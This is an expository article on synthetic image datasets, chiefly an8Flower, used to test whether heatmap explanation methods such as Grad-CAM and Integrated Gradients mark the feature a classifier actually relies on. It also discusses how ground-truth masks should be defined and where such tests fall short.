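# Synthetic images with a known distinguishing part or colour as a test of visual explanation methods

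## Why explanation methods need images with a known answer

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as goldfish, saxophone or indigo bunting. An explanation method is a procedure for finding which features of a picture led a trained network to its answer. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different results for the same picture and network. One way to test them is with artificial pictures whose classes differ in only one feature, such as the colour of a flower's petals. The designer knows where the evidence for the class lies, and can check whether an explanation marks that place.

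Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual design, in which a series of layers turns a colour image into a list of probabilities, one per class. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters over its input. Every filter produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A function called ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero, and pooling often shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer gives each class a number, the class score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

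An explanation method usually produces a heatmap. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, define a heatmap as assigning each pixel a value that expresses how relevant it is to the prediction of a label.

### How the heatmaps come about

The simplest heatmap is an activation map enlarged to the size of the image. *Network Dissection* (2017), which compares single filters with labelled visual concepts, enlarges its maps by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages. Deep layers have coarse grids, so the enlarged maps tend to be soft blobs. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, note that this works only for convolutional layers, since other layers have no grid to enlarge.

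Deconvolution gives finer detail. Zeiler and Fergus keep one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and run the network's operations in reverse until they reach the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that, except at the ReLUs, this is the same, or nearly the same, as computing a gradient (how much the activation would change if a pixel changed slightly). At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation stops the signal wherever the input was negative on the forward pass, while deconvolution stops it wherever the backward signal is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed stopping it in both cases and called the result guided backpropagation. It yields sharp pictures of the pixels that increased an activation. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional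 Neural Networks*, collected these variants in one library, on which Oramas and colleagues later built.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, however, guided backpropagation produces almost the same heatmap whichever animal it is supposed to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method to keep the classes apart. They take the activation maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every entry, and average it over the $Z$ grid positions to get one weight per map. The heatmap is the weighted sum, without its negative values:

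$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the commonly used VGG network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each value corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel input.

Gradients have a blind spot of their own. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is what raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight path from a neutral baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the actual image $x$:

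$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so $x$ gets a relevance of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in $F$. In general, the relevance values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The formula also gives a black pixel no relevance when the baseline is black, whatever the pixel's role.

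LIME and RISE need no access to the inside of the network. LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), cuts the picture into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and records the network's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to these records, giving more weight to copies close to the original and limiting how many patches the model may use. The linear model's weights for the patches are the explanation. LIME can have trouble with colour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledge that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

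RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims the image with many random masks instead of using patches. A pixel's relevance is the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. Each mask is a small random grid, enlarged smoothly to avoid adding sharp edges to the image.

### A heatmap on a bird's head

When a network identifies the species of a bird in a photograph, the heatmap is usually brightest over the head or upper body, whichever bird is in the picture, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022).

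When a heatmap highlights the stripe on a bird's crown, the network may recognise the species by that stripe. It may instead rely on the wing, or on the reeds behind the bird, in which case the explanation method has put the relevance in the wrong place. The photograph can't show which is true. A field guide can't either, because the network may have learned different marks from the ones ornithologists use to tell two species apart. A heatmap that peaks on the reeds is just as hard to judge, because the method may have misrepresented a sensible network or correctly shown that the network relies on the background.

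Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artifacts from altering the image, faults in the network, and faults in the explanation method. They instead derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are properties that any method ought to have. But axioms leave some room for judgement. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change to the first input, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

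### The usual tests and what is wrong with them

Many researchers test explanation methods on people. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmaps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made identical predictions. In a pilot study for *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), 33 participants saw explanations of bird classifications from four methods, including Grad-CAM, and had to judge whether a prediction was correct or pick the correct one from several. Studies like these measure whether explanations are useful to people, but not whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network used. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) argue in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* that human evaluation presupposes faithfulness and can mislead when it is missing.

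People and networks may rely on different evidence. Oramas and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues (2016) on answering questions about pictures, which suggests that humans and deep networks do not necessarily attend to the same regions even when they give the same answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training set in which every X-ray with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. The network will learn the cross as a shortcut, an unintended cue that predicts the class. A heatmap highlighting the cross would then be correct, but users would rate it poorly because they expected to see the tumour highlighted.

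A second family of tests compares the heatmap with an outline drawn by a person, instead of asking a person to judge the heatmap. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a localisation test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the pixels above 15% of the heatmap's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with the annotated box. On the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM missed in 56.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% for a plain gradient method.

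These numbers measure how well a heatmap finds objects. They measure how good an explanation is only if the network's evidence lies on the object and context is irrelevant. Petsiuk and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a road. If the road contributed to the answer "car", a heatmap that includes the road is correct but scores lower for it. A network may likewise detect cows by the grass. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf underneath. A correct heatmap can also score poorly when the network uses only part of the object. If it uses only a bird's head, a heatmap confined to the head is perfect but overlaps poorly with an outline of the whole bird.

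The third approach deletes pixels and measures how the network's output changes. In an early version, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball"; the picture also contained a ball. Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into a score for heatmaps. Their deletion test removes pixels from most to least relevant, as ranked by the heatmap, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A heatmap scores well if the probability falls steeply, which gives a small area under the curve. Their insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a heatmap scores well if the probability rises steeply.

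For the bird, this would mean blanking out the head and checking whether the network still identifies the species. But a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training set. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop for that reason alone, and *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) raises the same objection nine years later. The edit can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues admit that if the region they insert into a blank canvas is oval, the network may detect a balloon. Grün and colleagues found that the colour of the covering patch affects which regions are rated important.

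Better fillings help somewhat. A variant called ROAD (Remove and Debias) replaces the deleted pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, because the shape of the holes can otherwise reveal the class. Domeniconi and colleagues compared it with Average Drop, a popular measure that multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how far the class probability falls. A meaningless heatmap, with the value 0.5 at every pixel but two, did about as well as real explanations on Average Drop but scored low on ROAD. The filling is still a guess at what the picture would look like without the feature. With photographs, a guess is the best available, but an artificial bird can be made without its beak. Later datasets with removable parts build on this idea.

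Without a known answer, the tests also contradict one another. On ImageNet photographs, Vandersmissen and Oramas found Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients fairly close in the pointing game, with 86% and 82% hits. On Average Drop, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 15% and Integrated Gradients 97%. Part of this gap may come from how sparse the heatmaps are, which they found can strongly affect the scores. Multiplying a picture by a heatmap of scattered bright dots leaves very little of the picture to classify. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counts more than 400 measures, and they attribute the unreliability of many of them largely to the lack of any external reference.

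### Putting the answer into the pictures

A designer can instead supply that reference in advance by building the classes so that one known region separates them, then training a network on the images and checking whether the explanation marks that region. Oramas and colleagues introduced the an8Flower dataset for this purpose. In its simpler version, the classes differ only in the colour of one part of a flower. The only intended difference between the classes is called the discriminative feature, and the pixels it covers in an image form that image's ground-truth mask. The mask is determined by how the image was made, so no annotator has to decide what should matter.

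The argument behind such a test has four steps:

1. The discriminative feature alone determines the label. Neither the background nor any other part of the object carries information about the class.
2. A network that classifies new images accurately therefore uses this feature.
3. If the network uses the feature, its use should show up as high relevance in the region that the feature covers.
4. The overlap between the heatmap and the ground-truth mask therefore measures how good the explanation is.

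DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes the second step on a survey page as the central assumption of evaluation against ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues rely on it openly. Their dataset places coloured geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, and they infer from a test accuracy of around 99% that the networks decide by the shape. This inference would fail if the images contained a shortcut.

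## Classes defined by the colour of one part

All the images in an8Flower show the same 3D plant, which leaves little room for shortcuts. Oramas and colleagues gave one part of the plant a different colour in each class and kept the rest the same. In the simplest variant, an8Flower-single-6c, that part is the flower, and its six colours define the six classes. They presented an8Flower as a novel dataset designed specifically for the objective evaluation of explanation methods. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) called their own dataset the "first ground truth based and realistic testbed". They also described the flower images as closely related work, so their claim to be first seems to depend on the word "realistic".

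### From an eggplant to 6,000 images

The plant comes from the *Eggplant Tutorial*, a beginner's lesson for the 3D modelling program Anim8or. The tutorial explains how to build a plant with an egg on top. The user draws a pentagon and extrudes it (pulls its face outwards to make a solid) into a base and a stem. The top of the stem widens into the base of a flower, with leaves around the egg. The program then smooths the surfaces, and the user bends the stem and picks a material for each part, which sets its colour and shininess.

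Such a model is useful here because changing the material of one part changes its colour but leaves the shape, lighting and camera exactly as they were. A photographer who wanted the same picture in six colours would need six real flowers, which would also differ in petal shape, age and the way they caught the light.

Oramas and colleagues made the images for each class in four steps:

1. They gave the flower the colour of the class.
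2. They turned the plant through 360 degrees and rendered it from 40 viewpoints, at 300 by 300 pixels.
3. They cut five crops of 250 by 250 pixels from each rendering, one at each corner and one in the centre.
4. They rotated each crop by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 degrees.

This gives 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 images per class and 6,000 in total. Every image has a mask that marks the flower's pixels.

The bends in the stem are useful because they break the plant's rotational symmetry. A straight plant built from a pentagon would look the same after every turn of 72 degrees, so forty viewpoints spaced 9 degrees apart would give only eight different views, each repeated five times.

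The release page has single-6c, a larger variant called double-12c, and Matlab code for generating explanations. In double-12c, the class depends on both a colour and which part has it.

### What makes a feature discriminative

Every image in single-6c is the result of two inputs, $x = g(d, n)$. Here $d$ is the colour of the flower, and $n$ is everything else, including the shape of the plant, the viewpoint, the crop, the rotation and the background. The function $g$ stands for the rendering and the later cropping and rotating. The colour $d$ is the discriminative feature for the label $y$ if two conditions hold:

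- Each value of $d$ belongs to exactly one class.
- Everything else has the same distribution in every class, so that $P(n \mid y) = P(n)$.

With six equally large classes, $P(y \mid n) = 1/6$. A network with perfect information about the viewpoint, the crop and the stem, but none about the flower's colour, would be right one time in six.

The definition also gives a recipe for the ground-truth mask. Render the same view in all six colours, and the mask is the set of pixels that change:

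$$M(n) = \{\,p : g(d,n)_p \neq g(d',n)_p \text{ for some } d, d'\,\}$$

In single-6c this is very nearly the visible surface of the flower. But pixels on the outline may mix the flower's colour with the background, and a renderer that simulates light bouncing between surfaces would tint the top of the stem. A mask that left out such pixels would miss some places from which a network could infer the label.

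A designer can satisfy the second condition by keeping a property constant or by varying it in the same way in every class. In Single-6c, the shape and size of the plant and the colour of the stem are constant, while the viewpoint, crop and rotation vary. Each viewpoint occurs 25 times in every class, so it can't predict the label. Oddities of the procedure can't predict it either. For example, no image is upright, because the smallest rotation is 5 degrees, but the images are tilted in the same way in all six classes.

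The difficulty of the test depends partly on which properties stay constant. Domeniconi and colleagues place shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Their six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. An explanation method that merely marked edges would produce a heatmap scattered across such a scene, whereas in single-6c its heatmap would fall on the plant, and partly on the flower. Domeniconi and colleagues also included very small shapes to challenge methods that produce coarse blobs. By contrast, Arras and colleagues point out that every image in the flower dataset contains one flower, and all the flowers are the same size.

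An explanation that marks the whole plant isn't good enough, because the stem is the same in every class. The synthetic dataset in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) has one label for the pixels that locate the object and another for those that distinguish between classes. In single-6c, the plant would get the first label and the flower the second.

Single-6c can't test whether an explanation depends on the class it is supposed to explain. Suppose that two of the colours are red and blue. The flower explains both why a picture with a red flower scores high for "red" and why it scores low for "blue", so a method that produces the same heatmap for both classes isn't penalised. The test therefore doesn't reveal a weakness of guided backpropagation, which hardly distinguishes between the cat and the dog in a photograph that shows both.

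Arras and colleagues designed their images to avoid this problem. Each image contains 3 to 10 objects at random positions, and the network answers a question about them. The question determines which objects matter, so two questions about the same image can have different masks.

Their dataset and single-6c have an advantage over tests that delete pixels because both test the original network on unaltered images of the kind it was trained on.

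### Solving the task without recognising a flower

A colour histogram counts how many pixels of an image fall into each range of colours. It ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling them would not change the result. A histogram is enough to solve single-6c because the classes differ only in flower colour, and a classifier only needs to check which of the six colours is present. Light and shadow spread each colour over several shades, but somewhat wider ranges cover this variation.

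A very simple convolutional network can do the same. Give it one filter per class, each a single pixel wide, with weights $w_c$ and a threshold $b_c$ such that the filter responds only to the flower colour of class $c$. (This assumes that the colours are distinct enough for a weighted sum of red, green and blue to separate them.) Then add up the responses over all pixels $x_p$:

$$s_c^{\text{sum}} = \sum_p \mathrm{ReLU}(w_c \cdot x_p - b_c)$$

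For the correct class, the gradient of this score is $w_c$ at every pixel of the flower and zero everywhere else. A heatmap made from the gradient would match the mask perfectly. Yet the network would assign the same class to a car or a carpet of that colour, because its output does not depend on the petals or their position on top of the stem.

The network that Oramas and colleagues trained on the flowers resembles their eight-layer network for handwritten digits, which has five convolutional layers. Colour alone separates the classes, so there is no reason to expect that the network learned the shape of a flower, though it presumably could, and a good heatmap can't show whether it did.

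The colour of a single pixel is also enough. Replace the sum by a maximum:

$$s_c^{\text{max}} = \max_p \, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_c \cdot x_p - b_c)$$

This network gives the same answer as the first one on all 6,000 images, but its output depends only on the pixel with the strongest response. If the flower covers 5,000 pixels, a heatmap that correctly marks only this pixel covers 0.02% of the mask and scores close to zero. A heatmap that highlights the whole flower gets a perfect score, even though small changes to the other 4,999 pixels would not affect the network's output.

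Trained networks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Pooling that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood is a mild version of the maximum, and a network may well rely on a corner of the petals that stays visible from most viewpoints. Arras and colleagues raise this objection to intersection over union, the overlap measure that Oramas and colleagues use, and instead use measures that require only that most of the relevance lies on the right object.

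One argument for the full mask is that every pixel of the flower carries the same information about the class. This fits the dataset's aim, which Oramas and colleagues describe on the release page as evaluating the "coverage" of an explanation. A heatmap of the whole flower shows what separates the six classes, but not what a particular network used if that network relied on only a corner.

A network can distinguish all six colours with filters for only five, by choosing the sixth class whenever none of these filters responds. Its evidence for the sixth colour is then the absence of the other five from the entire image, not just from the flower, but the mask still marks the flower.

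In experiments with handwritten digits, Oramas and colleagues found features that respond to a gap, such as the empty space that distinguishes a 2 from a 0. The empty circles of Domeniconi and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since they differ from filled ones by the hole in the middle, where the background shows through.

A good score on single-6c therefore shows that an explanation method found the coloured region. This is difficult because much of the flower is an even patch of colour, so a method that mainly responds to edges will trace the outline and leave the inside empty. Coarse heatmaps spill over onto the background and the stem. The score doesn't show whether the network recognised the flower as a part of the plant. Testing that requires classes in which the same colour means one thing on the flower and another on the stem.

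### Forty views of one plant

The 1,000 images in each class come from only 40 renderings, with 25 versions of each. These versions are very similar. Two crops from opposite corners of a rendering still share 64% of their area, and the rotations differ by at most 20 degrees.

Oramas and colleagues report results from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. If the division is random, the training set contains on average about 19 of the 24 other images made from the same rendering as a given test image. Dividing the renderings instead of the images would be stricter, with 8 of the 40 viewpoints in each test set. Even then, the training set would usually contain a view 9 degrees away from a given test view.

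This is less serious here than it would normally be, when a network could do well by memorising the training images. The same viewpoint exists in all six colours, so memorising it doesn't reveal the class. A network that classifies the test images correctly must still be using the colour, even if it has seen nearly identical pictures before. The accuracy doesn't show whether the network could classify a differently shaped flower, or the same flower at half the size.

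The overlap matters more for the precision of the scores. A heatmap method that does badly on one version of a rendering will probably do badly on the other 24. The usual correction for samples that come in clusters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ the number of versions per rendering, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores of two versions of the same rendering. With $n = 1000$, $m = 25$ and a correlation of 0.5 (a value chosen only for illustration), the 1,000 images are worth about 77 independent ones. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 40. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, a short summary of the work, give spreads of between 0.25 and 2.63 percentage points for the single-6c scores, depending on the method. These spreads describe how much the results vary when the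 same 40 views are divided differently. They say nothing about how much the results would change with another plant, and small differences between methods deserve some caution for that reason.

### Later use of the dataset

Results from a second plant or a second research group would help here, but published scores on an8Flower are hard to find outside the original work. Researchers who took up the idea have tended to create their own images. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* cites the flowers as a model and introduces a new dataset with two kinds of label. Arras and colleagues wanted more variety, so they also built their own dataset, with 10,000 images and about 140,000 questions.

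Oramas returned to photographs in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), which compares a new method with the one from 2019. The 2019 method selects a small set of filters that matter for each class. The comparison used ImageNet and switched off the filters that each method had selected. In VGG-16, switching off the 2019 method's filters, about five per class, lowered the accuracy from 71.6% to 50.5%. Switching off those selected by the best variant of the new method, about ten per class, lowered it to 45.7%, while switching off ten random filters made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the selected filters matter to the network, but it doesn't test whether a heatmap marks the right place, as the flower images were designed to do. *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*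 (2023) also applies the 2019 method to photographs, in this case of birds and celebrities.

An early attempt to reproduce the paper by Oramas and colleagues was submitted for review in January 2019. It repeated only the experiments on handwritten digits and left out the flower dataset. One reviewer considered the results broadly in line with the original.

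## Classes defined by a colour on a particular part

In an8Flower-double-12c, the discriminative feature of each class is the combination of a colour and the part it appears on, either the flower or the stem. Oramas and colleagues kept the six flower colours of single-6c as six classes and added six more by putting the same colours on the stem. If red is one of the colours, a plant with a red flower and a plant with a red stem belong to different classes.

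In double-12c, the ground-truth mask covers the flower in six classes and the stem in the other six. This alone makes it a better test of explanation methods than single-6c. A method that highlighted the flower in every image, regardless of what the network used, would get a perfect score on single-6c but miss the mask in half the images of double-12c.

### What high accuracy rules out

Suppose that a network's output depends only on some property $z$ of the image. The best it can do is to choose the most common class for each value of $z$, which gives an accuracy of

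$$A_{\max} = \sum_z \max_y P(y, z)$$

The twelve classes are equally large, so each has a probability of 1/12. If $z$ is the colour of the painted part, it has six values, each shared by two classes. The network can predict only one of the two classes for each colour, so its accuracy is at most 6 × 1/12, or 50%. If $z$ is the part that carries the paint, it has two values, and the highest possible accuracy is 2 × 1/12, or about 17%. Random guessing gives about 8%.

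An accuracy well above 50% rules out both of these strategies, but the network may still fail to tell the parts apart in some images. If a network always gets the colour right, distinguishes flower from stem in a fraction $q$ of the images, and guesses the part in the rest, its accuracy is $q + (1-q)/2$. An accuracy of 90% then corresponds to $q$ = 80%. Such a network might handle five of the colours well and often confuse red flowers with red stems. Oramas and colleagues do not state how accurate their flower networks were, so these limits cannot be applied to them.

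The limits do stop the network from identifying the class by the colour of a single pixel, as it can in single-6c. In double-12c, a red pixel in the middle of the painted area looks much the same on the flower as on the stem, so the network has to combine it with something else in the picture.

### Area, outline and position

A network need not identify the part, because the narrow stem and rounded top of the Anim8or plant differ in several simple ways that it could use instead. Oramas and colleagues don't discuss these alternatives, but they follow from the design.

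One is area, because if the flower always covers more pixels than the stem, the colour-counting network that solves single-6c needs only a threshold $t$ for its sum $s_c$. It outputs "flower in colour $c$" when $s_c$ is above $t$, and "stem in colour $c$" when $s_c$ is positive but below $t$. Some crops may cut off part of the flower and bring the two areas closer, but the rule would still work for most images if the ranges of the two areas overlap only a little. The same network would classify a very thick red stem as a red flower.

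The outline would also be enough to tell the classes apart. A filter somewhat wider than the stem can respond to a strip of red with other colours on both sides, a pattern that is common on the stem and rare on the flower. Position is a third possibility. The crops shift the plant by at most 50 pixels and the rotations are small, so the flower probably stays higher in the image than most of the stem. The flower network was modelled on a digit network that ends in fully connected layers, which can use position because they have separate weights for each place in the grid.

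It is debatable whether these are shortcuts, since people also recognise a stem partly because it is long, thin and below the flower. If recognising a part only means distinguishing it from the other parts in the dataset, then a network that identifies the stem by its thickness does recognise it. But recognising a part usually also implies that the network would still find the flower if it were smaller or hung below the stem. Double-12c can't test this because every image shows the same plant. High accuracy shows that the network combines the colour with some property that correlates with the part, but it doesn't show which property.

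This matters less for scoring heatmaps than it may seem. Area, outline and position are all properties of the painted part, so relevance should still fall on that part or along its edge.

### The evidence on the unpainted part

The other part of the plant causes more trouble. Oramas and colleagues do not state in their text what colour the unpainted part has. But the first six classes are those of single-6c, in which the stem looks the same in every class, so the stem presumably keeps one ordinary colour whenever the flower carries the paint. The analysis below assumes that the flower, too, has one ordinary colour in the six stem classes, and that neither ordinary colour is among the six paints. (At least one of them has to be outside the palette. Otherwise, painting the flower in its ordinary colour and painting the stem in its ordinary colour would produce the same plant in two different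 classes.)

Under this assumption, an ordinary stem appears only when the flower is painted. It narrows the twelve classes down to six without any information from the flower itself. A network can then work out the class from two colours, wherever they are in the image:

- Red together with the ordinary stem colour means a red flower.
- Red together with the ordinary flower colour means a red stem.

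So a colour histogram can solve double-12c, just as it solved single-6c. The 50% limit holds for a network that uses only the colour of the paint, but not for one that uses all the colours in the picture. This gap seems more serious than area or outline, because the network can succeed without using shape or position.

It also affects the mask. Collecting the pixels that change between classes gives only the flower in single-6c, but both the flower and the stem in double-12c. The masks of Oramas and colleagues mark only one of these two parts in each double-12c image. Suppose that the flower covers 5,000 pixels and the stem 3,000, and that a network relies on both. A heatmap that marks exactly these two parts is a correct explanation for every class, but its intersection over union with the mask is 63% in the flower classes (5,000 of 8,000 pixels) and 38% in the stem classes (3,000 of 8,000).

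Two arguments support the narrower mask. The painted flower is enough to identify its class if the network can recognise it as the flower, whereas an ordinary stem never reveals the colour of the paint. A person asking why the network chose "red flower" would probably also prefer a heatmap of the red flower. Both are reasons why the painted part is the better answer for a reader, but the network may still have used the stem.

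Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made the opposite choice in *XAI-TRIS*. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, and each contains a tetromino (a shape made of four square blocks) on a noisy background. In the simplest version, one class has a T-shaped tetromino near the top left corner and the other has an L-shaped one near the bottom right. They point out that the absence of a shape at one location is as informative as the presence of the other shape elsewhere, so their ground truth includes both locations in every image, even though one shows only background. By this reasoning, the masks of double-12c should include the unpainted part.

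Trained networks do use the absence of features. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, searched networks trained on ImageNet photographs for patterns that lower the activation of a channel (the output of one filter). For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the VGG-19 network, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch showing the pattern that suppressed the channel most lowered it to 0.94. Channels that are important for particular classes often responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. These results make it hard to dismiss the possibility that a flower network would use the ordinary stem, though they don't prove it.

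### A design in which both parts are painted

A designer can avoid the problem by always painting both parts from the same palette and making the label depend on the pair. Clark and colleagues do this with tetrominoes. Every image contains both the T and the L, and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The image belongs to one class if both are added or both subtracted, and to the other class if one is added and the other subtracted. All four cases are equally common, so neither shape alone predicts the class, and the ground truth covers both. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction. The task isn't too hard for networks, since those that Clark and colleagues trained reached an average accuracy of at least 99.9%.

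Translating this directly into flowers would give the classes "same colour" and "different colours". That would be a poor test of colour-part combinations, since a network could again ignore the parts and just count the colours in the image. The rule has to change when the flower and the stem swap colours. With three colours, six pairs are enough:

| Flower | Stem | Class |
|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | A |
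| yellow | blue | A |
| blue | red | A |
| yellow | red | B |
| blue | yellow | B |
| red | blue | B |

Each row of class B is a row of class A with the colours swapped. If all six pairs are equally common, a red flower, a red stem, and the combination of red and yellow each occur equally often in both classes. A network that uses only the flower, only the stem, or only the list of colours therefore has an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, it needs both colours and some way of assigning them to the parts.

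A model could still use area to tell which part has which colour. If the flower is always larger than the stem, an image with more red than yellow has a red flower. The designer would have to vary the sizes so that the stem covers more pixels than the flower in half the images of every pair, and turn the plant upside down in half of them as well. Outline is harder to deal with, because the designer can make some stems thicker and some flowers narrower only until the parts stop being recognisable as a stem and a flower.

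The mask for this dataset should contain the whole visible flower and stem in every image, but not the leaves or the base. The leaves and base should get random colours from the same palette, independently of the class. Otherwise, the mask would include nearly everything colourful in the picture, and a method that merely found the plant would score well.

With this design, a heatmap that marks only the flower is wrong, because no network can do better than chance without information from the stem. In double-12c, the same heatmap might be right or wrong depending on how the network solved the task. A network may still use only some of the pixels within the mask, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge for their own images.

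In the paired design, the mask covers the same two parts in both classes, so a method that always highlighted the flower and the stem would get a perfect score without examining the network. Testing on Double-12c would expose such a method, at least if it always highlights the same part, so it would make sense to use the two datasets together.

### Balls and thorns

Designers can also distinguish classes by a property of a part other than its colour. In an8Flower-part-2c, a smaller variant by Oramas and colleagues, plants in one class have balls on the flower and plants in the other have thorns on the stem.

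Despite its name, part-2c requires less knowledge of parts than double-12c. The classes differ in both the shape and the location of the added pieces, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. A network could check whether the stem is smooth, or it could simply detect round balls anywhere in the image, since there are only two classes and every plant without balls must have thorns.

The mask is also harder to define for balls and thorns than for a colour. Recolouring a flower does not change which pixels it covers, but balls and thorns add pixels to the plant's outline. If the mask contains every pixel that differs between the classes, the mask for a plant with balls includes the places where thorns would have been, some of which are empty background next to the stem. A heatmap with bright spots there would look like a mistake, even if the network was using those pixels to check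 for a smooth stem.

In a caption, Oramas and colleagues list masks for "balls (on flower), thorns (on stem) and both" but don't explain which plants have both. They left part-2c off their release page and published no scores for it, so it has rarely been used as a test.

### Classes defined by a missing shape

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) introduced Disc-B, a dataset of 128 by 128 pixel images. Each image contains exactly two of three shapes (a triangle, a square and a disk), and its class is the missing shape. The shapes vary in brightness, rotation and position, so a missing shape has no set place in the image, whereas missing balls and thorns have places on the plant where they would be. Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke (2025) later released the images as *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B*, together with the weights of a trained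 classifier.

If an image contains a triangle and a square and its class is "no disk", it isn't obvious what the mask should mark. If a network classifies the image by detecting the triangle and the square, the mask should contain both shapes. If it instead checks for a disk directly, the evidence is spread over the whole image, because the disk could have been almost anywhere. The mask should arguably be empty, because no pixel shows the disk.

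Collecting all pixels that change between classes gives a mask of the visible shapes. The designer replaces the square with a disk to turn the image into one of class "no square", and replaces the triangle to turn it into "no triangle", so the mask covers both shapes. But this mask then covers every object in every image, and a program that finds objects without any access to the network would match it perfectly. Eckstein and colleagues observe that ordinary heatmaps often highlight all the objects here, and they consider this of little use to the reader. Such a heatmap may still be a correct account of what the network did.

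Clark and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they let their tetrominoes move and rotate. The absence of the L is still as informative as the presence of the T, but that absence no longer has a location, so their ground truth for these images contains only the shape that is present.

Eckstein and colleagues compared pairs of images instead of using a fixed mask. They trained a second network to translate images from one class to another, for example by turning the square into a disk. This narrows what has to be explained to, for example, why the image is "no disk" rather than "no square", and the evidence for that lies where the square was. They adapted existing explanation methods to use the translated image as a reference, which in Integrated Gradients, for instance, replaces the black baseline. To score a heatmap, they copied the highlighted area from the original image into the translated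 image and measured how far the probability of the original class recovered. Scores are close to 1 if a small area is enough to restore it.

On Disc-B, with a VGG-type network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.48 in its usual form, the same as a random heatmap, and 0.91 with the translated image as its reference. Grad-CAM went from 0.80 to 0.95. Subtracting one image from the other also scored 0.91, without using the classifier's internal workings. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a good pair of images, and the test can hardly distinguish a method that explains the network from one that finds the differences between two images.

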